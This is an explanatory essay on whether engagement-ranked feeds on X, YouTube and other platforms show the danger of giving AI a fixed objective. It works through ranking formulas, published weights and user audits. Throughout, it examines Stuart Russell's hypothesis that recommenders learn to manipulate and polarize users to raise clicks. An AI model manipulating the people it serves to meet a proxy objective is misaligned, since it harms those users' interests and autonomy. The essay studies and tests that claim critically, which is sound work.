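# Do engagement-maximizing recommender systems show the harm of giving AI a fixed objective?

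## What exactly is the claim about recommender systems?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as posts, videos or products. CHAI, an AI safety research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the Facebook News Feed, the Twitter timeline, Google News and the YouTube homepage as examples, and regards such systems as necessary because people produce so much content each day. The systems use information about the user. According to Digital Journal's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026), this includes what people have interacted with or posted, and details such as age, job, location and marital status. Much of this information is engagement, meaning records of users clicking, watching, liking, replying to or sharing an item.

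Suppose someone opens a video site to watch cricket highlights. The site has millions of videos and room for perhaps a dozen on the screen, so its software estimates how likely this viewer is to click on each candidate and puts the likeliest at the top. If the engineers built it to get as many clicks as possible, it has a fixed objective, which is a goal set in advance that the system doesn't revise to reflect what people want. The system still learns, because it updates its estimates of what this viewer will click with every visit, but its goal stays the same. A click on a video called "You won't believe what the umpire did" counts the same whether the viewer enjoyed it or felt cheated after ten seconds.

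Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who founded CHAI and co-wrote the most widely used AI textbook, thinks systems like this already do serious harm. He also thinks the harm has a general cause that will matter far more as machines become more capable. This second claim depends on a view about how AI researchers have defined intelligence.

### The standard model

In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, Russell (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee that AI researchers early on adopted a definition from philosophy and economics, under which machines are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate or a destination in a navigation app, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model and says control theory, statistics, operations research and economics follow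 it too.

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, gives two instances. A problem-solving program in a predictable setting gets a cost function and a test for the goal, and finds the cheapest sequence of actions that reaches it. A reinforcement learning system, which learns from numerical rewards for what it does, gets a reward function and a discount factor. It then learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected value of

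r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. For the video site, r might be 1 for a click and 0 for no click. With γ = 0 only the immediate response counts, which is myopic training. With γ close to 1, engagement that follows much later also counts towards the score of today's recommendation, which is long-horizon training.

Russell argues that outside the laboratory, or an artificial world such as a Go board, people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly. Whatever they leave out has a weight of zero, so the machine will give up any amount of it for a tiny gain in what does count. getAbstract's *Human Compatible AI*, a summary of an interview with Russell, presents this as a mathematical result that hard optimization of an incomplete objective pushes the ignored variables to extreme values.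 The result holds only if the ignored variable trades off against the one that counts. If viewers only ever clicked on videos they were glad to have watched, a click-maximizing site would serve them well even though its objective left out gladness.

In the essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell proposes instead a machine whose only aim is to realize human preferences. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are and treats human behaviour as evidence about them. A system that maximizes clicks also uses human behaviour, but it treats that behaviour as the goal.

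### The argument in *Human Compatible*

The best-known version of the claim is a passage in Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019). Content-selection algorithms on social media, he writes, are typically designed to maximize click-through, the probability that the user clicks on the items shown. Russell argues that an algorithm does this better by changing the user's preferences so that they "become more predictable" than by offering items the user already likes to click on. It can then show the user items they are likely to click on, which brings in more revenue. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click. Like any rational entity, the algorithm "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which here is the user's mind. Among the consequences Russell lists are the resurgence of fascism and potentially the end of the European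 Union and NATO. He attributes all this to a few lines of code and asks the reader to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

A site can get more clicks from a viewer whose interests narrow, because that viewer is easier to predict. Suppose the lunchtime viewer wants cricket on half of days and music on the rest, and nothing in the record shows which kind of day it is. A site that offers one video at a time will get a click half the time, whichever it offers. If the viewer loses interest in music and wants cricket every day, the site can get a click every time.

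But "predictability" can't be quite the right word, because a viewer who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and worth nothing to the site. The argument requires the stronger condition that the system can reliably get a user to click, and it also requires that users with extreme political views tend to meet that condition.

The claim also requires the system to discover all this. The premise about extremists' clicking habits is about people, and researchers with access to click records could check it. Whether an algorithm learns to exploit those habits depends on how engineers train it, and NATO's fate depends on many other things. A reader could accept the premise about clicking habits without accepting the other two claims.

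### How Russell has restated it

*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes the same mechanism, but says the algorithms learn to manipulate people in pursuit of a "long-term objective" and that the effect "may be contributing" to polarization and extremism. Russell supports this with a Wired article he wrote with Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg. According to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), the article blames adaptive reinforcement learning in news feeds, together with bots, for a rise in political radicalism, and calls for something like clinical trials before companies deploy such algorithms. Because the article is a call for trials, it is weak evidence of what their results would be.

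Russell gives the fullest account of the mechanism in an interview for the World Economic Forum from 2022 or earlier. He explains that the algorithm represents a person only as a click history, say the last 100 or 1,000 interactions, and that its policy maps this history to the next item. Training adjusts the policy to maximize the long-term rate of clicking. Russell argues that the way to do that is to send a chain of content that makes the person "more susceptible to clicking" on later items. Each nudge is small, but there are hundreds a day. Nobody needs to have planned this. He calls polarization a by-product and gives the companies some benefit of the doubt about their intentions.

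This version fixes the problem with the word "predictable" and also changes the objective. The book describes a system that maximizes the probability of a click, while the interview describes one that maximizes clicking over the long run. The difference matters because a system that scores only the next click has no obvious reason to give up a click today to make the user more pliable next month.

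In the same interview, Russell said that the companies keep the relevant records private, and he called the analysis of the available data suggestive but not conclusive. He said algorithms have learned to manipulate people, "at least according to the mathematical models that we built".

Russell's testimony of July 2023 is similarly hedged. He wrote that "theoretical analysis and simulations suggest" that recommenders manipulate users through a long process of behaviour change, citing a 2022 paper he co-wrote with Micah Carroll, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Anca Dragan. He based the premise that extreme users are more predictable on "common sense", and presented greater polarization as something one would expect to follow. He said that the companies' secrecy prevented the large-scale experiments that could test any of this. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, made a stronger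 claim about the same paper, announcing that it "revealed" that certain recommender systems try to manipulate their users.

In December, Russell (2023) made the claim without his earlier qualifications in *Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, submitted to a Senate forum on AI. He presents recommenders as an early example of the King Midas problem, his name for AI systems that pursue fixed but misspecified objectives. In trying to maximize clicks or engagement, he writes, "they learn to manipulate humans and polarize societies." The statement is short and draws on his July testimony, so the unqualified wording may reflect lack of space more than new confidence. It cites no new evidence for the claim. Russell's account of manipulation has hardly changed since 2019, and the qualifications he has made concern how well anyone can support it.

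Russell himself worries in *If We Succeed* that a machine might gradually mould a person's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. He raises this as an open problem for the new model of AI, which has no fixed objective. If he is right, removing the fixed objective would not by itself remove the incentive to change people.

### A request for evidence

In April 2021 a reader of Russell's book posted *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. Freitas-Groff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but was surprised by the claim that this was already happening. Making people more predictable is hard, and Freitas-Groff expected any gain from it to be lost in noise and far smaller than the gain from showing people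 what they would already click on.

Freitas-Groff also distinguished changes in preferences from changes in information. A site may introduce a viewer to an unfamiliar YouTube channel, leading the viewer to click on the channel's other videos. The site has gained future clicks, but the viewer may want the same things as before and have only found a new source of them. Russell seemed to be making the stronger claim that algorithms change what people want even when their information stays the same. One commenter in the thread doubted that the distinction is so clear and asked which side of it a division of opinion over abortion would fall on.

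Another reply included a proposal for an experiment and a rival explanation. Extreme political content also gets clicks in the short term, so training would probably produce the same recommender even if such content did nothing to make anyone's views more predictable. Somebody else compared recommenders to partisan news channels, which, according to many anecdotal accounts, have changed their viewers. Together, these remarks describe how a recommender could change people without any strategy to do so. People click on extreme content, so the system shows them more of it, and the exposure changes them.

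The thread also contains a further argument for the rival story. Changing somebody's politics presumably takes many recommendations that the person accepts, and each of those already gets a click. The immediate clicks should then be worth far more to the system than any later change in the person's behavior, and they would be enough to explain the recommendations. Russell could answer that many small later gains add up, and under long-horizon training they might. The size of those gains depends on how people respond, and neither side had measured it.

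Some participants got stuck on whether a recommender can do anything "intentionally". A better question, which came out of the same thread, is whether the effect on users' preferences helps explain why training produced this recommender and not another one. Russell's argument works only if the answer is yes, while the rival explanation works just as well if it is no.

### Four claims

Under both stories, a user could end up with more extreme views and a feed that matches them, so evidence of that outcome doesn't show which story is right. The case is easier to assess as four claims that can be true or false separately.

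The *proxy claim* is that ranking by engagement gives people content that they themselves judge worse than what another ranking would give. Clickbait is the clearest case, and Russell uses it as an example. According to getAbstract's summary, recommenders learned to promote headlines that people tap on and end up disliking. Because the claim is comparative, the evidence must show that users would judge another ranking's results better, not just that they dislike some of what they click on. Testing this requires data on the same people's revealed preferences (what they seem to want, judging by what they do) and stated preferences (what they say they want or value when asked). Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a recent study of X's "For You" feed that bears on the claim.

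According to the *side-effect claim*, ranking by engagement harms users or society, for example through polarization or lower well-being. This could be true even where the proxy claim fails, since people might love a feed that makes them hate their neighbours. The natural test is to randomly assign some users a chronological feed (posts from followed accounts, newest first) and leave the others with the usual engagement-ranked one. After some weeks, researchers can compare the groups' well-being or their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and towards the other. Such an experiment would miss effects that reach both groups. According to getAbstract's summary, respected newspapers now write teaser headlines because clickbait works. A participant with a chronological feed would still see those headlines.

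The *drift claim* is that repeated recommendations change what users want, although nothing in the system aims at that change. This is the last step of the rival explanation. Click histories alone can't establish it, because a person whose views were already changing would click on different things and so get different recommendations. Researchers would need to vary the recommendations at random and then see what people choose when the recommender no longer picks for them. They would also need to distinguish a preference shift, meaning a change in what someone wants to see or how strongly, from someone merely learning that a channel exists, as in Freitas-Groff's YouTube example.

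Russell's own claim is the *strategy claim*, that the system learns to choose items because they make users more predictable or easier to satisfy later. Experiments on users can show that people are changeable, which the claim requires, but supporting the claim also takes evidence about what the training rewards, how far into the future it counts those rewards, and whether the data let the system learn how today's recommendation affects next month's clicks. A simulation can show that a learning algorithm finds such a strategy when its simulated users are changeable in the right way. For a real platform, the strongest evidence would be a recommender that passes over the video a viewer is most likely to click today in favour of one that changes the viewer's tastes and brings in more clicks later.

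## What do feed algorithms actually optimize?

In the interview, Russell describes an algorithm trained to maximize clicking over the long run. The core of most large feeds is simpler. A model predicts how the viewer will respond to each available post, and the software adds up those predictions using weights chosen by engineers, then puts the posts with the highest totals at the top.

A post's position in a feed affects how much engagement it gets. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds, according to an essay by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Moehring (2023), in *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement*, measured the effect of position in Reddit's largest politics community. Reddit's ranking code was public, so Moehring could recompute the scores and examine moments when one post narrowly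 overtook another. Because posts with almost equal scores are otherwise similar, a difference in how many comments they receive is probably due to their positions. Moving from second place to first raised the number of comments by 43.6%.

Companies care about advertising revenue and whether people come back, but their software can't use either goal to choose between two posts, because nobody can measure how that one choice affects next year's revenue. As Narayanan points out, the company does find out at once whether the viewer liked, replied to or ignored each post. Companies therefore use engagement as a proxy, and their developers know it has limits.

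### From thousands of posts to one screen

X, formerly Twitter, has also published much of its ranking code. *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* quotes the company's 2023 description, in which the system fetches candidate posts, ranks them with a machine learning model, and then applies filters.

The 2026 version works similarly. According to JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose writer reviewed the code with AI help, the software first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Others come from a model that turns the viewer's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves posts that look promising.

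The ranking model makes dozens of predictions about each candidate. How likely is this viewer to like the post, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it? How many seconds will the viewer spend looking at it? The software then combines the answers into one score:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that this viewer takes action i on this post, and wᵢ is the weight of that action. Unwelcome actions such as reporting have negative weights. For viewing time, pᵢ is a predicted number of seconds instead of a probability.

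The software then adjusts the ranking. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one prolific account doesn't fill the screen. Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow lose a quarter of their score. The software may move one little-seen post by a small account up to around fifteenth place, which gives X a chance to learn whether people like it. It also spaces out similar posts. Fifty posts remain, and after checks for spam and rule-breaking, the viewer gets 35 of them, with advertisements in between.

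### Two posts change places

Twitter published its weights along with its code in March 2023. Social Media Today lists the positive weights, and PostEverywhere, which sells social media posting tools, lists the two negative ones.

| Predicted response | Weight in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Viewer replies and the author engages with the reply | 75 |
| Viewer replies | 13.5 |
| Viewer opens the author's profile and likes or replies to a post | 12 |
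| Viewer opens the conversation and likes or replies | 11 |
| Viewer opens the conversation and stays at least two minutes | 10 |
| Viewer reposts | 1 |
| Viewer likes | 0.5 |
| Viewer watches at least half of a video | 0.005 |
| Viewer gives negative feedback, such as "not interested" | −74 |
| Viewer reports the post | −369 |

Take a cricket fan with two posts waiting. One is a photograph of a ground at sunset, which the model gives a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. The other demands that an umpire be sacked, and has a 5% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a reply. If likes and replies counted equally, the photograph would win easily, by 0.21 to 0.09. With Twitter's weights the scores are

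photograph: 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 13.5 = 0.235

umpire: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 13.5 = 0.565

and the umpire post goes first. Now suppose the model also sees a 0.5% chance that this fan will mark the umpire post "not interested". That takes off 0.005 × 74 = 0.37, leaving 0.195, and the photograph is back on top. A tiny probability of annoyance is enough to undo the advantage of the replies.

JOPR explains that the weights multiply predictions about one viewer, and that the formula never subtracts points for reports other people have made. People were therefore wrong to conclude from X's 2026 weights, −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like, that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions also need large weights to have any influence, so a weight of 13.5 for replies doesn't mean that Twitter considered a reply 27 times as valuable as a like.

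### What X has published since

Twitter's 2023 release left out the trained models because publishing them would have exposed users' data, so outsiders could read the formula for calculating engagement but couldn't compute the probabilities that went into it. Narayanan still considered the formula the most important part of the release, because no major social media platform had published one before (*Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Knight First Amendment Institute).

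In January 2026, X released new code built around a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and Elon Musk promised an update every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said the release lacked the kind of transparency that would help anyone understand how X works.

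The release of 13 August 2026 disclosed much more. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, says it included the weights, the filters and a ranker that outsiders can run. A reply now had a weight of 5, ten times that of a like, compared with 27 times in 2023. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20. The models that estimate the probabilities had also changed, so the weights alone don't show that replies had become less important to the ranking.

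X had also begun to count how long people look at a post. In 2023 Narayanan was pleased that Twitter seemed to ignore this, because people stare at trashy things they would never choose to share. The August 2026 formula gives 0.004 points for each predicted second, so 125 predicted seconds count as much as a like predicted with certainty. In October Musk described new models to predict viewing time and whether people read a post to the end. X didn't explain how much these predictions would count, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

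Nobody outside X can confirm that the live service uses exactly the published settings, which is a reason for caution about any single number. But the general design is the one Narayanan describes across the industry.

### YouTube: clicks, minutes and stars

YouTube has changed its main objective more openly than most companies. Until 2012 it ranked videos by the chance of a click, and misleading or sexualized thumbnails spread across the site, as Narayanan recounts in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. It then switched to expected watch time, which counts an ignored video as zero minutes and one abandoned after a minute as one.

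The change to watch time hurts clickbait. Suppose a video called "You won't believe what the umpire did" has a 20% chance of a click, but those who click leave after 15 seconds. Its expected watch time is 3 seconds. Match highlights with a 5% chance of a click and an average viewing of eight minutes have an expected watch time of 24 seconds, eight times as much. Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, wrote in *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) that views fell by 20% as soon as the company introduced watch time, but YouTube kept using it.

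*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes the resulting system. One neural network cuts millions of videos down to hundreds, and a second ranks those. The engineers trained the second network on videos that people had clicked on or passed over, and weighted each click by the time the person then spent watching, so that the network would predict watch time as well as clicks.

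Watch time is also a flawed target, since people can spend an hour on something and regret it. By 2019, according to Zhao, Hong and colleagues in *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, the ranker for the "watch next" panel had one group of targets for engagement (clicks and watch time) and another for satisfaction (likes and similar judgements). Engineers set the weights of the two groups by hand.

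YouTube also asks some viewers to rate a video they have watched from one to five stars, according to Goodrow. The company counts only time spent on videos rated four or five stars as "valued watchtime". Few people fill in the surveys, so YouTube trains a model on the answers to predict how everyone else would have responded.

Unlike click counts, the surveys bring users' stated preferences into the ranking. But the system still optimizes for proxies, because it uses predicted survey answers alongside predicted clicks and watch time. YouTube hasn't published how much weight each prediction gets.

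### Rewards that come later

All the predictions described so far are about how a user responds to a single recommendation. Training on them is therefore myopic, even when the system predicts watch time for a long video.

Long-horizon training usually estimates a value Q for taking action a in situation s:

Q(s, a) = r + γ × (expected value of the best action in the next situation)

where r is the immediate reward and γ is again the discount factor. Suppose a one-off comic clip has a 5% chance of a click and adds 0.02 to the expected value of later visits, while the first episode of a cricket series has a 3% chance of a click and adds 0.10. With γ = 0 the clip wins, 0.05 to 0.03. With γ = 0.9 the series wins, 0.12 to 0.068. The system has given up a likelier click now for more clicks later. As with Freitas-Groff's unfamiliar YouTube channel, it need not have changed anyone's tastes to profit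 from this.

Large companies do use such methods. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes a reinforcement learning system deployed at YouTube. It was one of several programs that proposed candidate videos, and a separate model ranked them. The reward added up a viewer's activity over the following 4 to 10 hours, a far shorter period than the months over which someone's politics might change.

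Facebook engineers Gauci, Conti and colleagues (2018) explained in *Horizon* that the company used reinforcement learning outside the feed to decide whether to send or drop certain notifications. It replaced a system that had predicted immediate responses. Later effects matter for notifications because one that gets a tap today may also make the person tired of them.

*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao et al., 2025) describes a system trained at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, to increase the value of the whole relationship between a user and a video maker. The system is rewarded for each click, substantial view, follow and gift, which the designers treat as steps from discovery to loyalty. It multiplies the score that the ordinary ranking system gives a video, so a video can rise because showing it now should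 lead to more follows or gifts later.

A user may not meet the same author again for a long time, and Kuaishou keeps only a limited record of each user's behaviour, so the engineers could link one interaction to the next in only 47% of cases. They therefore trained another model to predict what the relationship would look like at the next meeting, and used its predictions as training data. Gifts followed only about 0.01% of recommendations, so the system also had to rely on clicks and views to learn about them. In live tests, it produced higher user satisfaction and higher profits than competing methods. Li and colleagues' system doesn't need to change anyone's preferences to work, but it is rewarded for deepening an attachment over many meetings.

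The kind of system Russell describes, which maximizes clicks over the long run, therefore exists, at least as a component. The published cases use reinforcement learning to propose candidates, time notifications or adjust a score, while models that predict immediate responses handle much of the rest. X's published formula has no term for next month's clicks. Whether a longer horizon rewards a system for changing its users is a separate question.

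### Selection by experiment

A company can also pursue long-run effects without a long-horizon model by running A/B tests. Engineers give a random group of users a changed version of the feed and compare them with users who keep the old one, on measures such as time spent or days active. They keep the change if the numbers improve. Covington and colleagues wrote that YouTube constantly tuned its ranking objective this way.

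Suppose engineers test two ranking models, both trained only on immediate responses. The second happens to favour serials slightly, and people who start a serial come back the next day. After four weeks, users given the second model have made 1% more visits, so the engineers keep it, perhaps without knowing why it did better. After hundreds of such tests, the feed may be very good at bringing people back, although none of its models was trained to predict return visits or rewarded for them.

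The same process could favour a change that makes users easier to please or more dependent on the feed, if the effect appears in the company's measures before the test ends. A change that drives people away after a year would pass a four-week test, so slow effects don't influence which changes the company keeps unless somebody looks for them.

*Focusing on the Long-term* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes experiments at Google that measured how search ads change people's later inclination to click on ads. People who saw poor ads learned to ignore ads in general. Google then gave ad quality more weight and halved the ad load on mobile search. Google was choosing a product partly for how it changes users' behaviour, which is close to what worries Russell, but the result was fewer and better ads.

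Engineers can account for long-term effects even in a formula that scores only immediate actions. X gives points for a predicted follow, and a follow tends to affect the viewer's feed for years. The model predicts only the follow, but the people who set its weight can consider the later visits it may lead to.

### Who changes the weights?

Engineers often change a feed algorithm's weights. Twitter kept its 2023 weights outside the main code because they needed frequent adjustment, and it had already updated the published file once by the time Narayanan wrote about it. The changes in 2026 are better documented. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a commentary made with the help of AI, Mick reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and, by early December, −55.72.

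It is hard to tell from the weights alone whether X became stricter about unwanted posts, because only their relative sizes affect the order of a feed. The weight of a like also rose, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty fell from the equivalent of about 86 likes to 79. But it grew by nearly 30% relative to the weight of a copied link, which stayed at 20 points.

Some changes respond to what the feed has been rewarding. Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, said that the reply prediction was the largest cause of people seeing ragebait, posts written to make them angry. People replied angrily to such posts, so the model predicted more replies and the feed showed more of them. According to 404 Media's *X's algorithm feeds off ragebait and impacts Democrats more, study finds*, Bier said X had responded with a 15-fold boost to the reply prediction for friends' posts. JOPR found a smaller boost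 in the code. For original posts between people who follow each other, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, which makes it four times as large. Strangers' posts kept the old weight, so they ranked lower relative to friends' posts than before.

The July 2026 change seems to have had an effect. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, one user counted the first 300 items in the feed and found that the share from followed accounts had risen from 27% to 37%. This is only one feed, and other things may have changed in the meantime.

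Other adjustments were responses to people who write posts to suit the algorithm. In November X added labels for posts that fish for replies, and X says such posts get no credit for predicted replies. Mick found most of the necessary code active but couldn't confirm the last step, because one switch isn't public. Money and law also affect what feeds show. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four, and the 2026 code contains a filter for Brazil's election rules. Facebook's best-known change of weights, in 2018, was also a company decision.

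The model's objective is fixed during training, but the company can revise it within weeks. Users can influence those revisions by complaining, answering surveys or leaving, and X says it will consider code that outsiders submit. But tapping "not interested" mainly changes the model's predictions, and X decides how much the tap counts.

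## Does engagement measure what users want?

Engagement gives a company that ranks posts plentiful evidence of people's tastes, because even a viewer who never answers a survey leaves a record of every video watched and every post ignored. It also reflects real choices. If somebody claims to love documentaries but watches cricket highlights every evening, what they watch is arguably better evidence of their tastes than what they say. Economists have tended to trust revealed preferences over stated ones for similar reasons, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) explain in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. What people say may not predict what they do, and they may say what they think the questioner wants to hear.

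A feed can only benefit people if they use it, and people do use engagement-ranked feeds. Twitter's randomized experiments found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed than with a chronological one. One argument for engagement ranking is that nobody should overrule people's choices about how to spend their time.

If engagement is a misleading proxy for what users want, there must be some reason people keep choosing posts they judge worse than others they could have had.

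### Chips and salad

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) use an example to explain why engagement may not measure users' preferences. A party guest finds a bowl of potato chips within reach and eats nearly all of them. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping that somebody will take the bowl away. A well-meaning host who goes only by consumption will refill the bowl either way, though the same policy would be fine for a bowl of salad.

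In their model, two selves share one user. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app at all. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Four quantities describe a session:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is interested.
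- W is the value of whatever else the person could be doing for the length of one item.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the person goes on to the next one without making a decision. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

A session then has two phases. In the first the reflective self is getting something out of the feed. This lasts 1/(1−q) items on average, and each brings a net gain of v − W. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the person can only leave when an item fails to hook the impulsive self. That adds p/(1−p) items on average, each of which costs W and gives nothing back. Adding up the phases gives

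session length = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

utility = (v − W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

If the utility would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both quantities are zero.

With W = 1, v = 1.5, q = 0.9 and content that has no pull on the impulsive self (p = 0), the person looks at 10 items and gets a utility of 5. If the site switches to clips that each end on a cliffhanger, p rises to 0.8, sessions grow to 14 items and utility drops to 1. If the site had instead reached 14 items by finding videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, utility would have risen to 7. An A/B test on session length would rate the two changes equally.

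If the site keeps raising p, sessions reach 15 items when p is 5/6, and utility falls to zero. If p rises any further, the person stops visiting, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". They remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. A site tracking session length along this path would see steady improvement until its users left.

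Moreish content can also be better, though. Suppose an item's value v rises with its pull p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Raising p from 0 to 0.5 then lengthens sessions from 10 items to 11 and raises utility from 5 to 6. Utility then falls, reaching zero when p is about 0.9 and sessions last nearly 19 items. For this kind of content, longer sessions indicate higher utility only up to 11 items. How much harm engagement ranking does therefore depends on the site's content, and the site can't determine that harm from session lengths alone.

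The platform in this model wants its users to be happy, but it fails because it infers their happiness from their behaviour. A charity with the same data would make the same mistake, so the failure doesn't depend on greed. This is a problem for Russell's alternative as well as for the standard model of giving AI a fixed objective. A machine that treats human behaviour as evidence about preferences will also keep refilling the bowl of chips for someone who wants to stop eating them, unless it has a good account of how people end up doing things they don't want to do.

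The model is also limited by its assumption that the reflective self can always stay away, which means the average visit never leaves the person worse off than not visiting. It can therefore show how another ranking might serve people better, which is all the proxy claim requires, but not how a feed might make their lives worse than having no feed.

### Can users steer the feed themselves?

A user who notices the problem might try to solve it by refusing tempting items. Shirali (2025) works out what this strategy would require in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*. In the model, the user's reflective self decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and the impulsive self determines how long the engagement lasts.

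Shirali gives the example of a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose pressing play on the singer leads to 12 songs on average, and pressing play on calm music leads to 4. If the listener accepts whatever comes up, a system that maximizes listening will always offer the singer. It will offer calm music only if the listener accepts the singer less than one time in three, since a third of 12 is 4.

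A user who refuses the singer has to sit in silence, which is worse than listening, and the better recommendations only come later. Shirali proves that users can steer the system if they plan ahead beyond a critical horizon, while those who don't are better off accepting what it offers. Steering is also harder because the system starts from data about all users, and many of them do want the singer.

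The horizon can be long, but even a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click with no benefit of its own, shortens it a lot. The click lets the listener show disinterest without giving up the music. A "not interested" button could work this way. Shirali assumes, however, that the system has already learned how its users behave and responds to them as well as it can, and a real platform may do neither.

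### Ratings of Twitter posts

The audit by Milli and colleagues tests the proxy claim fairly directly. Over two weeks in February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States, who installed a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and hid the page so that they couldn't see the posts yet. The researchers also fetched the ten newest posts from the accounts each person followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and reported how each post made them feel and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

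The table shows the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), a unit for comparing effects across surveys. An effect of 0.1 SD is small. A positive number means the measure was higher for the engagement-ranked feed.

| Outcome | Difference from chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political posts only | +0.75 |
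| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of political posts | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards a political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Readers' view of their own side after reading | +0.08 |
| Wish to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wish to see such posts, political posts only | −0.18 |

Across all posts, people wanted what Twitter's algorithm had picked slightly more (by 0.06 SD) than what a chronological feed would have shown them. The proxy claim is therefore false as a general statement about Twitter when the alternative is a chronological feed. But this small gain is over a very weak baseline, because a chronological feed's only information about what people want is whom they follow.

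For political posts, the algorithm did worse than no ranking at all by users' stated preferences. Twitter's experiments show that people spend more time with the ranked feed, so time spent and stated preference seem to diverge here. The effect isn't large, and it is an average, so many people may have been happy with their political posts.

Readers reported more happiness with the ranked feed, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected them to be happier and less angry. They reasoned that companies test whether their rankings bring users back, and that pleasant feelings should make people return.

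Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person, made up of the ten posts that person most wanted to see out of the roughly twenty already collected. This feed does best on stated preference because they chose the posts on that basis, but it also contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness, and less partisan and hostile material than the engagement-ranked feed.

This is less of an improvement than it sounds, because the new feed gave readers more of what they asked for, and that included an echo chamber. Partisanship fell almost entirely because the feed showed fewer posts from the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because it showed fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. For example, a Democrat would have seen fewer Republicans insulting Democrats and about as many Democrats insulting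 Republicans. The new feed also did not have a significantly different effect on what readers thought of either side.

This drawback may be avoidable. The pool of posts was tiny, and engagement ranking had picked about half of it, so polite posts from the other side may have been scarce. When the researchers used hostility only to break ties between posts that a reader wanted equally, hostile content fell a great deal without any increase in posts from the reader's own side. Earlier work on Facebook by other researchers found that ranking by stated preference instead reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group.

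The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43% in a national election survey). They also rated twenty posts in a row, unlike normal Twitter use. The audit covered the algorithm at only one point in early 2023, and X has changed it many times since.

### Likes agree with people's values, replies don't

A newer study of X is less direct but gives more information about where the mismatch might come from. For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 US users of X in September and October 2024. Each filled in a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. A browser extension collected their "For You" feed, which X's algorithm ranks, and their "Following" feed, which contains posts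 from accounts they followed. A language model trained on human judgements then labelled the values each post expressed.

To see which values the algorithm amplified, the researchers looked at which posts from followed accounts it promoted into "For You". It favoured posts that expressed rule-following, security and tradition, and held back posts about caring and dependability. They then compared the algorithm's ranking of values with each person's own, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and 0 if they are unrelated.

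Participants' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with those of the accounts they followed, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. The average correlation with the values the algorithm amplified was −0.15. Participants thought the algorithm favoured values closer to their own than the ones it actually amplified.

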